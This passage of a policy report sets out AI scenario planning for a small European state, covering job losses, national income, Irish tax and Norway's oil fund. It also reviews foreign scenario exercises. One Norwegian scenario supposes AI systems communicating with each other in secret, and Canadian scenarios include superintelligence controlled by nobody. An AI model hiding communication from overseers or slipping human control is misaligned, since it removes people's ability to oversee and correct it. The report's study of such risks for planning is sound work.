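The 7% total is the most doubtful figure. It describes the United States, and it assumes that AI replaces every job with at least half of its tasks exposed to automation and leaves all other jobs intact. Small improvements in AI can therefore change the estimate a lot. Suppose 7% of jobs meet the threshold today and another 15% have between 40% and 50% of their tasks exposed. If better AI adds ten percentage points to every job's exposure, the estimate rises from 7% to 22%.

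Other national estimates are just as uncertain. Abildgren and Jensen, at Denmark's central bank, calculate that AI could add between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years. Recent growth has averaged 0.5%, so AI might barely change it or might triple it.

The zero for health professionals comes from the rescaling. Before rescaling, their index is 3.73 and the index for general clerks is 5.67, a much smaller relative difference. If the same formula used these original values, health professionals would lose 5.8% of their jobs and general clerks 8.9%, with the national total still at 7%. In the example state, clerical losses would fall from 18,000 to about 10,000, and 2,900 health professionals would lose their jobs instead of none.

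Neither version is correct, because a relative index has no natural zero. The ESRI version probably exaggerates the differences between occupations, and the original values probably understate them. Planners should run both versions before deciding how many retraining places to offer clerks. The researchers checked their results with another exposure index, by Tolan and colleagues, and found a similar pattern across income groups. But that index also dates from 2021, so the check provides little evidence about the effects of newer AI.

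The groups are also broad. The group for technicians and associate professionals includes both construction supervisors, with an original score of 3.5, and financial accounts managers, with 5.5. Smaller groups would separate them, but each would have too few survey respondents for reliable results. This problem is worse for a state of 2 million people than for Ireland.

The results show unemployment at its worst point because they are based on the assumption that nobody finds new work within the year. This assumption matters most if the losses come slowly. If 76,800 jobs in the example state disappeared at once, 7.7% of workers would be unemployed. If they disappeared over five years and each person took a year to find another job, about 15,400 people, or 1.5% of workers, would be out of work at any one time. Doorley and colleagues also leave out new occupations that AI might create, which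 would improve the outcome, and the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs, which would worsen it.

### Observed employment in Ireland

The Irish data point to weaker hiring of young people rather than widespread layoffs. The Department of Finance sorts sectors by their risk of AI disruption, and Reuters reported the department's first results in February 2026. Employment in the high-risk sectors, which include technology and finance, grew by about 4% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 6.25% in the low-risk sectors. Among people aged 15 to 29 in the high-risk sectors, employment fell by 1%.

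Hrynczuk, who works at the department, presented newer figures in May. Between the year to March 2024 and the year to March 2026, employment in high-risk sectors grew by 1.5% overall but fell by 4.3% among young people. However, employment grew more in medium-risk sectors (6.6%) than in low-risk ones (5.0%), which would be unexpected if AI risk were the main influence on hiring.

The change is largest in technology. Fortune (2026) reported that employment in the sector fell by 20% among people under 30 between 2023 and 2025, but rose by 12% among those aged 30 to 59. According to Hrynczuk, the sector employed 37.5% fewer young people in the first quarter of 2026 than three years earlier. That fall is large enough to take seriously, although a single quarter's figure for one age group in one sector is likely to be noisy.

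It is less clear that AI caused it. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and junior staff are usually the easiest to stop hiring. The Department of Finance (2026) said only that AI "may be beginning to influence employment patterns", and that the labour market remained relatively tight overall. Hrynczuk calls the figures "early signals, not final conclusions". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland's labour market emerges as a global front runner* also reports that Ireland is creating AI jobs at two to three times the pace of other EU countries.

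Students seem to have reacted to the weak hiring already. The number of applicants whose first choice was an ICT degree fell from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, while total applications rose. If hiring recovers, Ireland could be short of programmers in 2030.

ESRI's simulation picks the people who lose their jobs at random within each occupational group, so a 45-year-old programmer is as likely to be picked as a 25-year-old. But in the technology sector, older workers have gained jobs while young ones have lost them. A graduate who never gets hired costs the state less in lost tax than an experienced worker who is laid off, but may need support for longer. To account for this, a planner could run the model a second time with all the losses among workers under 30.

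### Danish and other register studies

Denmark has better data for finding the cause, because researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

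In Denmark, young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations also fell, by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter of it.

That is strong evidence against a large early effect, but it has two gaps. If all firms stopped hiring graduates because they expected AI to do the work soon, adopters and non-adopters would look the same, and the authors acknowledge that this would hide an effect. The data also end just before AI use took off. In Kjeldsen's *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn*, the share of Danish firms using AI rises from 15% in 2023 to 42% in 2025. The data from the first study therefore cover chatbots that helped with parts of a job, not the agents of 2026 that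 can work alone for hours.

Norwegian data, which extend later, also show little change. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector jobs up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment has grown by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. Employment has fallen among young software developers, but young people in the most exposed fifth as a whole show no comparable decline. The paper also cites a Swedish study that found a 5.5% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, and Finnish research that found no effect.

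They also publish their comparison on a dashboard that they update every month. A small state whose employers already report wages monthly to the tax office could build something similar cheaply.

The most recent large study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows the payrolls of 3.5 to 5 million employees at American firms up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. The study does not attribute all of it to AI, since the gap shrinks after accounting for education and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT.

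### Is 7% still an upper bound?

Doorley and colleagues suggest that their central case could be considered an upper bound, because its job losses and wage gain are both higher than other estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.9% to 1.1%, and McKinsey expected wages to rise by 0.35%. But job losses lower household incomes while wage gains raise them, so a case with high values for both is not the worst case for incomes. The study's grid includes a worse one, with 10% of jobs lost and no wage gain.

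The 7% figure still looks high for the next year or so. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026, and that these workers estimated it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their time. Even if employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, a country with a million workers would lose 14,000 to 22,000 jobs. The savings would have to be three to five times as large to reach 7%. The surveys behind these figures don't cover AI that runs without a worker, such as an automated phone line, so the true figure could be higher.

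Meng and Chen also show why a finding of "no effect" should not reassure ministers too much. They re-estimated two comparisons based on American household surveys and found that neither could rule out the extreme case in which all the time saved becomes lost employment. AI use is still so limited that even this extreme would be hard to see in the data.

The 7% figure is no longer a safe upper bound for 2030, because it is based on what economists thought AI could do in 2023, and AI can do far more now. On the middle trajectory chosen for the example state, AI can do most remote work by 2030. If employers then cut half of the state's 340,000 clerical, ICT and business jobs, those losses alone would equal 17% of all employment, well outside ESRI's grid.

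The example state should therefore use the Irish result as its middle case and add a low and a high case. The low case, 2%, matches the share of working time that workers say AI saves them now. The high case, 20%, is a judgement rather than an estimate, and allows for cuts on the scale just described. At the example state's average index, a 20% national job loss would mean that 39% of clerical workers lose their jobs.

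### Foreign employers, exports and emigration

The Irish method treats job losses as thousands of separate events spread evenly through each occupation. In a small state, many of the losses may depend on a few decisions at foreign head offices. Suppose 40,000 of the example state's clerical and business workers work in 20 foreign-owned service centres, each employing 2,000 people. The model removes about 13% of these jobs, or 5,200. Every centre could cut 260 jobs, mostly by hiring fewer graduates, or two or three centres could close and leave towns without their main employer.

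The average may also be too low. If parent companies closed half of the centres, 20,000 jobs would be lost instead of 5,200, and the state's total would rise from 76,800 to 91,600. If each of those 20,000 jobs also supported half a job in local shops, restaurants and building firms, the total would be 101,600, or just over 10% of all workers. The government should therefore ask its largest foreign employers which functions they expect to automate and when their leases and contracts end. Some will refuse to answer, but the lease dates may be public.

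Planners should split each exposed occupation by where its customers are, to treat exported services separately even when local firms provide them. An accountant who works for the bakery next door and one who works for a bank in Frankfurt have the same exposure score, but the second can lose the work if the bank starts using AI.

Exports can also grow. If AI reduces the labour needed for each order by 13%, a firm needs 15% more orders to keep all its staff. That much growth is difficult for a firm that already dominates its market, but quite plausible for one with a tiny share of a huge foreign market. Whether the firm wins those orders depends partly on having AI models as good as its rivals'.

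Emigration can make the damage look smaller than it is. Young graduates, whose hiring has weakened most, are also the most able to leave, especially from an EU country, whose citizens can work anywhere in the Union. If 10,000 of the example state's 76,800 displaced workers moved abroad, the share of the workforce out of work would fall from 7.7% to 6.7%. Welfare spending would also fall. But the state would have paid for their education and lost the taxes they might have paid over the next 40 years.

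In a country that relies on foreign workers, the unemployment rate can understate job losses. Nearly half of Luxembourg's workforce commutes from France, Belgium and Germany, so many job losses there would hardly affect its unemployment rate. A government that looks only at unemployment could also mistake emigration for a recovery in jobs, so a scenario should give the number of people in work and the size of the working-age population.

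## National income and tax revenue

When AI takes over people's work, the money saved goes to AI suppliers as fees, to business owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. In a small state, many of those suppliers, owners and customers are abroad. The country can therefore become more productive but keep only part of the gain.

### GDP and gross national income

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, whoever owns the firms. Gross national income (GNI) measures what its residents earn, so it leaves out profits that belong to foreigners and adds income from abroad. The money from AI enters the two measures at different points:

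| Flow | GDP | GNI |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to foreign model and cloud suppliers | Deducted as an import | Deducted |
| After-tax profits of foreign-owned firms | Included | Deducted |
| Tax that those firms pay at home | Included | Included |
| Dividends and interest on assets held abroad | Left out | Added |
| Changes in the market value of those assets | Left out | Left out |

These measures can differ widely, as they do in Ireland. So many multinationals book profits there that the government prefers modified GNI (GNI*), which removes more of their effects. According to *Irish Economy and Public Finances* (2026), published by the state's debt agency, the NTMA, GDP grew by 8.0% in 2025 and is forecast to shrink by 0.7% in 2026. GNI* grew by 4.7% in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 3.1% in 2026. A minister who looked only at GDP would see a boom followed by a recession, even though residents'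 income is forecast to keep growing.

Investment figures can also mislead. In the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*, Ireland's Department of Finance warns that new data centres create few jobs directly and that much of their equipment is probably imported. Yet this spending raises domestic demand, a popular measure in Ireland that doesn't deduct imports. Robert Kelly, chief economist at the Central Bank of Ireland, notes that domestic demand grew strongly in early 2026 because of spending on AI and data-centre equipment, while GDP contracted sharply.

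### Splitting a gain of €1.2 billion

Suppose AI does the work of 40,000 people in the example state who each earned €30,000 a year. Assume for now that they all find other work at the same pay. The country then has everything it produced before plus €1.2 billion of output from their new jobs, a gross gain of 2% of GDP.

Their old employers save €1.2 billion in wages but pay €500 million to foreign AI suppliers, so profits and GDP rise by €700 million. If foreigners own 40% of these firms, €280 million of the profit is theirs. The state taxes it at 15% and collects €42 million, and the other €238 million counts as foreign income even if the owners reinvest it locally. GNI rises by €462 million, so residents keep 38.5% of the gross gain. In general:

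GNI gain = (gross gain − fees) × (1 − foreign share × (1 − tax rate))

The table shows the GNI gain for other prices and ownership shares, assuming that firms use the same amount of AI at any price:

| Fees to foreign suppliers | 20% foreign-owned | 40% foreign-owned | 80% foreign-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250 million (half price) | €789 million | €627 million | €304 million |
| €500 million | €581 million | €462 million | €224 million |
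| €1 billion (double price) | €166 million | €132 million | €64 million |

In this case, price matters more than foreign ownership. Doubling the price costs residents €330 million, while doubling foreign ownership costs them €238 million. This is because fees are 42% of the gross gain, while foreign owners keep only 34% of the profit after paying tax. If foreigners owned more than about 49% of the firms, ownership would matter more. Tax matters less than either, since raising the rate from 15% to 25% would keep only another €28 million at home, even if no foreign firm left as a result.

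Prices can also change much faster than ownership, but firms can switch models if fees rise too far. Suppose an open-weight model would deliver 80% of the gross gain, or €960 million, and cost €300 million a year to run on rented foreign machines. Firms would be €660 million better off with it than without AI, so they would drop the frontier model once its fees passed €540 million. A price rise could then reduce GNI by at most €26 million. If the frontier premium were large, with the open-weight model delivering only 40% of the gain, firms would keep paying for the frontier model until its fees passed €1.02 billion.

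### When cheap AI benefits importing countries

Residents are better off in every cell of the table than they would be without AI, even though the country pays foreigners for it, because the AI is worth more to the country than it costs. Small states import medicines and aircraft for the same reason, and one that insisted on making its own would be poorer.

Residents can gain more if employers have to compete. If competition makes employers pass half of the €700 million on to customers as lower prices, foreign owners' after-tax share falls to €119 million. Residents then keep €581 million if all the customers are local, but only €231 million if they are all abroad, because the savings from lower prices also go to foreigners. The case for cheap AI is therefore weaker for a country that mainly exports the services AI makes cheaper.

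The result also depends heavily on how many of the 40,000 displaced workers find new jobs. If only half did, as the UK's Transformation Economy scenario assumes, their new output would be worth €600 million. After €500 million in fees, GDP would rise by €100 million. Foreign owners would take €238 million, so GNI would fall by €138 million, even though the firms that adopted AI had become much more productive. If four in five found work, GNI would rise by €222 million. GNI would break even if about 24,600 people, or just over 60% of those displaced, found work.

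Cheap AI is good for an importing country if suppliers or open-weight models compete on price, most of the savings reach local people, and most displaced workers find work that pays about as well. Access to the AI also has to last, because employers cannot quickly rehire the people it replaced.

### Ireland's corporation tax

Some small states earn money from the AI boom abroad. Ireland taxes companies that profit from it, and Norway owns shares in them.

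Corporation tax should bring Ireland €34.1 billion in 2026, more than a fifth of government revenue, and most of it comes from very few companies. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), an analysis from the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, estimates that three groups paid 46% of the total in 2024, or roughly €13 billion, of which two technology groups paid almost €11 billion. Cronin does not name the three, but RTÉ, the public broadcaster, reports that they are thought to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly. The estimates are rough because the companies publish little about their Irish subsidiaries. *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026) puts the top three's share at 43% for 2025.

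If the two technology groups paid half as much as in 2024, Ireland would lose about €5.5 billion a year, most of its expected 2026 surplus of €6.7 billion. Without all the receipts that officials consider "potentially transitory", the budget would be €12.1 billion in deficit. The Currency's *Budget 2027 and the best laid plans* disputes this way of measuring the risk, arguing that multinationals now do more real business in Ireland, so less of the tax depends on decisions driven by tax rules. That is a fair point about the risk of companies leaving, but companies that stay can still earn less and therefore pay less tax. The third group's payments offer some protection because an AI crash would not directly reduce sales of weight-loss drugs.

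Corporation tax is only part of the exposure. The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026) reports that multinationals in three sectors account for almost €3 in every €10 the state collects in tax and social insurance. Technology workers are well paid, so layoffs would also reduce income tax revenue.

The Department of Finance has estimated what a fall in US share prices would do to Ireland. Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* gives the results. In the central scenario, US shares fall by about 10% and recover gradually:

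| Effect on Ireland within a year | Change |
|---|---|
| Domestic economy | 1.6% weaker |
| Investment | −4.5% |
| Exports | −2.6% |
| Personal consumption | −0.7% |
| Employment growth | 0.7 percentage points weaker |

If US shares fell by 20%, domestic demand would fall by about 3.25%. This is a severe case, but Norway's fund uses a much more severe one.

### Norway's oil fund

Norway has invested its oil and gas income abroad since 1996 through the Government Pension Fund Global. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth 21,286 billion kroner, with 70% in shares. Some of those shares are in companies that sell AI, so if more of the world's income goes to the owners of these companies, Norwegians get some of it.

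The fund's manager publishes stress tests of rare but plausible disasters. The "AI correction" in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* assumes that spending on AI fails to raise productivity as investors expect. They lower their forecasts of company earnings and demand a higher return for holding shares. The fall spreads beyond technology as people feel poorer and funding becomes scarce. Central banks cut interest rates, which raises the value of bonds:

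| Asset | Value at end of 2025 (billion kroner) | Change in value | Gain or loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| **Whole fund** | **21,286** | **−35%** | **−7,439** |

The loss comes to about 1.3 million kroner for each Norwegian. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cause a smaller loss, reducing the fund's value by 30%. The test excludes currency movements, but the krone has weakened in several past crises, which made the fund's foreign assets worth more in kroner. The manager gives no probability for the scenario. A test of a world split into rival economic blocs produced a slightly bigger loss of 37%, and the two scenarios could happen together.

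A year earlier, the AI scenario had reduced the fund's value by 18%. The estimate nearly doubled because AI investment had grown, a few companies had come to dominate the market, and the manager made the scenario more severe. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) explains that many of the largest companies depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure and access to advanced chips. Owning more of them therefore reduces risk less than it seems to.

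Even so, the bank advises against limiting the fund's holdings of any company or sector. AI has also raised share prices outside the technology sector, so a sector limit would miss those companies, and limits on single companies would have lowered returns in the past. This advice is reasonable for a fund that can wait decades, but a government that relies on the fund for its annual budget may have less time. Norway aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, so a loss of 7,439 billion kroner would eventually reduce annual spending from the fund by about 223 billion. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, warns in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* that tax revenue could fall at the same time, while unemployment and social security costs rise.

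Few small states could build such a fund in time to offset what they pay for AI. At a return of 4%, the example state would need €12.5 billion in foreign assets, or 21% of GDP, to earn back its €500 million in annual fees.

### Why scenarios need both a boom and a crash

Norway and Ireland have so far gained from the boom. Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund earned 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, its highest half-year return in kroner. In Ireland, The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links record November receipts to both strong technology earnings and a new minimum tax rate.

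Governments risk treating this income as permanent. Ireland's net spending has grown an average of 10% a year since 2022, according to Fiscal Council figures in The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026). Ireland has saved about €20 billion in two funds, but it plans to put aside only 13% of its corporation tax from 2026 to 2030, and Cronin argues that it should save more.

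Suppose the example state collects €400 million a year in tax from a few foreign technology companies. A boom raises this to €600 million for three years, and the government spends the extra €200 million a year on 5,000 more nurses. A crash then reduces the tax to €200 million a year. The government is €400 million a year short, or 0.7% of GDP, and has to borrow, raise taxes or lay off nurses. If it had saved the extra money, it would have been €200 million a year short and could have covered that from savings for three years.

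A state with no AI companies to tax can lose directly from a boom, as chips, electricity and the best models become more expensive and its exporters face rivals with better AI. A crash could still reduce demand for its exports and the value of its residents' savings. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB eurozone households exposed to US tech firms* puts eurozone households' exposure to US tech firms at €440 billion. Buyers could benefit if failed projects left cheap data-centre capacity behind, but labs that lost their investors might raise prices.

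Share prices can crash while AI keeps improving. In August 2026, economists writing on the ECB's blog argued from the history of earlier technologies that share prices were likely to fall. Even if AI succeeds, profits may rise more slowly than investors expect, according to the summary in Cyprus Mail's *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026). Planners should therefore vary the financial shock separately from AI capability. Otherwise they will miss the case in which AI displaces workers just as tax revenue and public savings fall.

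These values would suit the example state, assuming that it has a €6 billion reserve fund invested like Norway's:

| Variable | Boom | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| World share prices | Up 50% over two years | Down 50% within a year |
| Annual tax from foreign technology companies | €600 million | €200 million |
| Reserve fund | Gains €2.1 billion | Loses €2.1 billion |
| Foreign data-centre projects | Go ahead early | Stop for two years |
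| Price of frontier models | Doubles because capacity is scarce | Test both a halving and a doubling |

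## Writing the country scenarios

The example state now has a range of values for the pace of AI progress, its access to models and chips, its jobs and its national income. Combining these values in every possible way would give thousands of possible futures, but a cabinet can seriously discuss only about four.

### Combining the drivers

Planners choose two or three drivers that the government doesn't control and list every combination of their possible outcomes. They remove any that are contradictory and keep three to five that would force different decisions. For each one, they write a dated chain of events and a set of numbers.

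For the example state, the main drivers are the pace of progress and the access level. Access is negotiable, so the set needs at least one scenario in which it stays open and one in which it doesn't. Three paces and four access levels make 12 combinations:

| | Open | Restricted | Too expensive | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Keep: Slow Road | Strike out | Strike out | Strike out |
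| **Middle** | Already in the national strategy | Merge with Locked Out | Keep: Priced Out | Merge with Locked Out |
| **Fast** | Keep: Flood | Merge with Locked Out | Merge with Priced Out | Keep: Locked Out |

On the slow trajectory, the best models hardly improve, so open-weight models can do almost the same work even if 18 months behind. No lab could charge ten times today's price for long, and the US government would gain little by denying foreigners abilities they could get from a downloaded model. That rules out three combinations, but only if the lag stays short. If China stopped releasing open-weight models, planners should put the three combinations back.

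The combination of fast progress and open access stays, although it may look just as contradictory because Washington blocked a much weaker model in June 2026. If open-weight models were only six months behind, a block would achieve little.

The next test is whether the nine remaining combinations would lead to different decisions. One practical way to check is to ask the finance ministry to sketch a budget for each and merge any whose budgets look the same. Restricted access calls for much the same preparation as withdrawn access, so it becomes the first stage of Locked Out. If the best models are too expensive, the government has to move to cheaper ones whether progress is fast or steady. Most national strategies already assume steady progress with open access, so the state can use its existing strategy as the comparison instead of writing a new story.

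### The example state's four scenarios

Planners can now add the other variables. They can pair fast progress with scarce chips and, in at least one scenario, a financial crash with heavy job losses. All four scenarios assume that the government keeps its current policies and has no backup for the AI assistants its officials use.

| | Slow Road | Priced Out | Flood | Locked Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
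| Main events | 2027: new models bring smaller gains. 2028: open-weight models nearly catch up | Early 2028: AI shares crash. Mid-2028 to mid-2030: labs short of money charge ten times as much | 2029: AI does most AI research. 2030: anyone can buy AI that outperforms experts | April 2029: only approved users get the best models. April to October 2030: no foreigners do |
| Open-weight lag | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |
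| Officials' time lost through worse access | None | €96 million | None | €65 million |
| Buying 1,000 AI chips | €26 million, 3 months' wait | €26 million, 3 months' wait | €86 million, 18 months' wait | No export licence |
| Jobs lost by 2030 | 20,000 | 76,800 | 200,000 | 48,600 |
| Displaced workers who find new jobs | Four in five | Half | Half | Half |
| Change in annual national income | +€110 million | −€265 million | −€690 million | −€515 million |
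| Financial markets | Calm | Crash | Boom | Boom |

The first three job figures are the low, middle and high estimates from the Irish method. Priced Out can use the middle estimate, even though most employers in that scenario rely on open-weight models, because the estimate is based on what economists expected of AI in 2023. Locked Out starts from the low estimate, because local firms can't get the best AI, and adds the closure of half the country's foreign-owned service centres.

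The income figures are based on the earlier case in which AI did the work of 40,000 people for €500 million a year. At that price, residents gain €11,550 a year for each displaced worker who finds a similar job and lose €18,450 for each who doesn't. In Flood, half of the 200,000 displaced workers find similar jobs, so the country loses €690 million a year. If four in five did, it would gain €1.1 billion a year. In Locked Out, most of the loss is the pay of people whose employers have left.

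These figures leave out tax from foreign technology companies. The crash in Priced Out cuts that tax from €400 million to €200 million a year, just as 76,800 people lose their jobs.

### Locked Out in full

A written scenario should start with its assumptions. This one assumes that progress is fast, open-weight models are 18 months behind the frontier, and the government introduces no new policies. It also assumes that developers keep control of their AI, because the scenario is about access.

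By the end of 2027, all 50,000 officials have an AI assistant at €20 a month. The assistants save 250,000 hours a month, about what 1,700 people work, so the finance ministry leaves 1,500 posts vacant. The hospitals' booking system runs on an American frontier model.

In early 2029, AI does most of the research at the leading American labs, and the time between new models keeps shrinking. In April, a new model finds flaws in power-grid software faster than engineers can fix them. The US government limits the best models to approved users. After some negotiation, the example state gets approval for 10,000 of its officials but for none of its companies. Local accountants and programmers have to use open-weight models that are as capable as the best models were in October 2027.

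The country has 20 foreign-owned service centres, which employ 40,000 people to process invoices and insurance claims. Most of the parent companies are American and have approved access at home to AI that can now do this work. They announce the first closures in September 2029. By the end of 2030, ten centres have closed and 20,000 people have lost their jobs. Another 10,000 jobs disappear from the shops, restaurants and building firms that depended on the centres.

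In April 2030, criminals use a foreign company's account to attack an American pipeline. Washington withdraws the best models from all foreigners, but Americans keep their access because the labs can now check users' nationality. Washington also stops chip exports to the country. The country's government tries to buy 1,000 chips the same day but can't get a licence.

The hospital booking system stops, and telephone staff book only 7,000 of the usual 10,000 appointments a day. The hospitals take 20 working days to train enough extra staff, and by then the backlog has reached 60,000 appointments. Other ministries are short of the 1,500 officials they never hired.

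Approved users get their access back in October. By the end of the year, job losses since 2027 total 48,600, and half of the people affected have found other work. Another 5,000, mostly young graduates, have emigrated, so the unemployment rate has risen by only 1.9 percentage points. Residents earn about €515 million less a year. The state's reserve fund, which owns shares in AI companies, has gained €2.1 billion.

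The dates matter because they show how early the government must act. With an 18-month wait for delivery, it would have had to order its chips by October 2028 to have them when the models disappeared, which is six months before the first restriction, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

### How Canada, the Netherlands and Norway did it

Canada, with over 40 million people, and the Netherlands, with 18 million, are much larger than the example state, but neither country's exercise needed a large staff. On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, met in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, for a one-day workshop. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed what the next generation of AI could mean for national security.

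*AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report, combines five rates of progress with high or low human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. The organisers kept five of the 30 combinations. In one, progress stalls, and in another, AI stops just short of matching people at everything. The other three involve superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), controlled by rival powers, a single power or nobody.

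A small administration could copy the workshop almost exactly, including the background paper that participants received beforehand. It should also publish its reasons for leaving out any scenario, as the organisers did. For example, they left out a scenario in which AI only matches human abilities, because they expected AI to become superhuman almost immediately after that. Readers who disagree can add that scenario back. Each scenario starts with a list of assumptions, followed by its implications and possible policies, and then a story.

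The written scenarios cover the world as a whole and include little about Canada, so a small state would still have to work out the national consequences. One of them has also partly come true early. In that scenario, AI agents can complete programming tasks that take an expert hours or days by 2030, but the best models could already do 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026.

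The workshop notes also show how a group's loyalties can shape its conclusions. Participants who discussed a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence found no benefits in it, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Those who discussed an American monopoly debated benefits as well as dangers. Some participants pointed out that the United States is Canada's ally, but Washington's order in June 2026 did not exempt allies. In a small capital, where the experts probably all know each other, the organisers should ask someone to argue against the group's view.

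The Dutch exercise is better on national consequences. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025) examines how AI could threaten or strengthen Dutch national security over the next three to five years. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues at the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, did the research for the Dutch intelligence service and the authority for digital infrastructure. They interviewed experts and held a workshop in spring 2025 for people from government, think tanks and the AI sector.

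The Clingendael Institute's *Scenarios for the next three to five years* starts from two main uncertainties: how much access the Netherlands has to the latest AI and how widespread AI becomes. These gave four possible worlds, and the team kept the three that differed most from the present. In the first, powerful open-source AI is available to everyone, including terrorists. In the second, AI agents are everywhere and competition is fierce. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese AI.

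The team dropped a scenario in which American and Chinese companies dominate with closed models and the Netherlands has very limited access. That scenario would have been useful a year later, when Anthropic withdrew its models. A small state should keep at least one scenario close to the present, since the next crisis may require only a small change from current conditions. The team also left human-level AI out of its scope, which is hard to justify after AI's progress in 2026.

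The assessment is the part most worth copying. The Clingendael Institute's *From foresight to execution* includes a table with estimates of how each scenario would affect the six national interests in the Dutch government's security strategy: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order together with the country's freedom to act. A small state could make a similar table with its own ministries as the rows. In Locked Out, the health ministry's row would contain the backlog of 60,000 appointments, and the labour ministry's row would contain the ten closed service centres.

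The Dutch scenarios are weaker on public finances. In the Clingendael Institute's *Plausible Tomorrow 2*, AI replaces junior lawyers, designers and programmers while most of the profits leave the EU. Governments must then raise income tax or cut welfare and healthcare, but the scenario doesn't give the size of the budget gap. Writers can easily add a rough figure. In Flood, 100,000 people in the example state remain without work. Paying each of them €12,000 a year in support would cost €1.2 billion, or 2% of GDP.

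In Norway, the only small state of the three, Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) examined the narrower question of how superintelligence in 2030 would affect human rights, depending on who controls it. Teknologirådet is the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, and NIM is the Norwegian Human Rights Institution. Two people from Teknologirådet and three from NIM led the project.

All four of their scenarios assume that superintelligence exists by 2030 and that the United States and China lead the race. Only control varies:

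- **Companies:** Norway buys superintelligent services from abroad. Hospital queues shrink, but the suppliers offer no guarantees and Norwegian courts can't hold them to account.
- **States:** Norway has its own superintelligence. Public services improve, surveillance grows, and parliament and the courts struggle to restrain the government.
- **International bodies:** the great powers agree on limits after their systems start communicating with each other in secret. Rights fare best here, though small countries have little say in the rules.
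- **Nobody:** thousands of groups run their own systems, and the state can no longer protect its citizens.

The other assumptions stay the same, so a reader can see what difference control makes. The two institutions also apply a similar set of rights to each world, including fair trials and privacy. A ministry with five people to spare could do the same with its own legal duties, such as providing healthcare.

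But the scenario with state control assumes that Norway has already spent part of its oil fund on a national AI company and that the company has succeeded. Whether to make that investment is one of the biggest decisions the Norwegian government could face, so the scenario should have left it open. A small state should likewise leave its own major decisions open when it writes scenarios.

The Norwegian Board of Technology also planned wider participation for a project on human-level AI. Its *Scenarios for artificial general intelligence* describes an expert group and workshops with stakeholders and citizens. Citizens could be especially useful in a small state, where the officials who write the scenarios may also run the services they describe.

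### Should scenarios have probabilities?

None of the three exercises assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Clingendael team rejects forecasting, calling it "impossible as well as detrimental" in a field that changes so quickly. Probabilities can also cut discussion short, because many officials will stop thinking about a scenario once they see it has a 10% chance.

A finance ministry still needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. If Locked Out had a 5% chance in a given year, the expected loss would be about €26 million. At 30%, it would be about €155 million, which would justify spending much more on prevention. If the scenarios don't include probabilities, ministers will probably assume their own and not tell anyone. *AI National Security Scenarios* itself uses a probability when it argues that governments should plan for human-level AI or superintelligence even if the chance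 within five years is only 5%.

Planners can get most of the benefit of probabilities by assigning them to single events after writing the scenarios. Forecasters can estimate, and later check, whether the United States will block foreigners from a frontier model for more than three months before 2030. Nobody can check a probability for the whole Locked Out scenario, because the world will never match every part of the story. Each estimate should also show when it was made, because new results can make it outdated. Teknologirådet and NIM cite a survey published in 2024 in which 2,778 AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming people at most kinds of task by 2047, but few planners would rely on that figure after AI's results in 2026.

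### Do vivid stories mislead?

Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. Suppose that Locked Out requires five events, each with a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is then about 17%, though a minister who has just read the scenario may find it almost inevitable.

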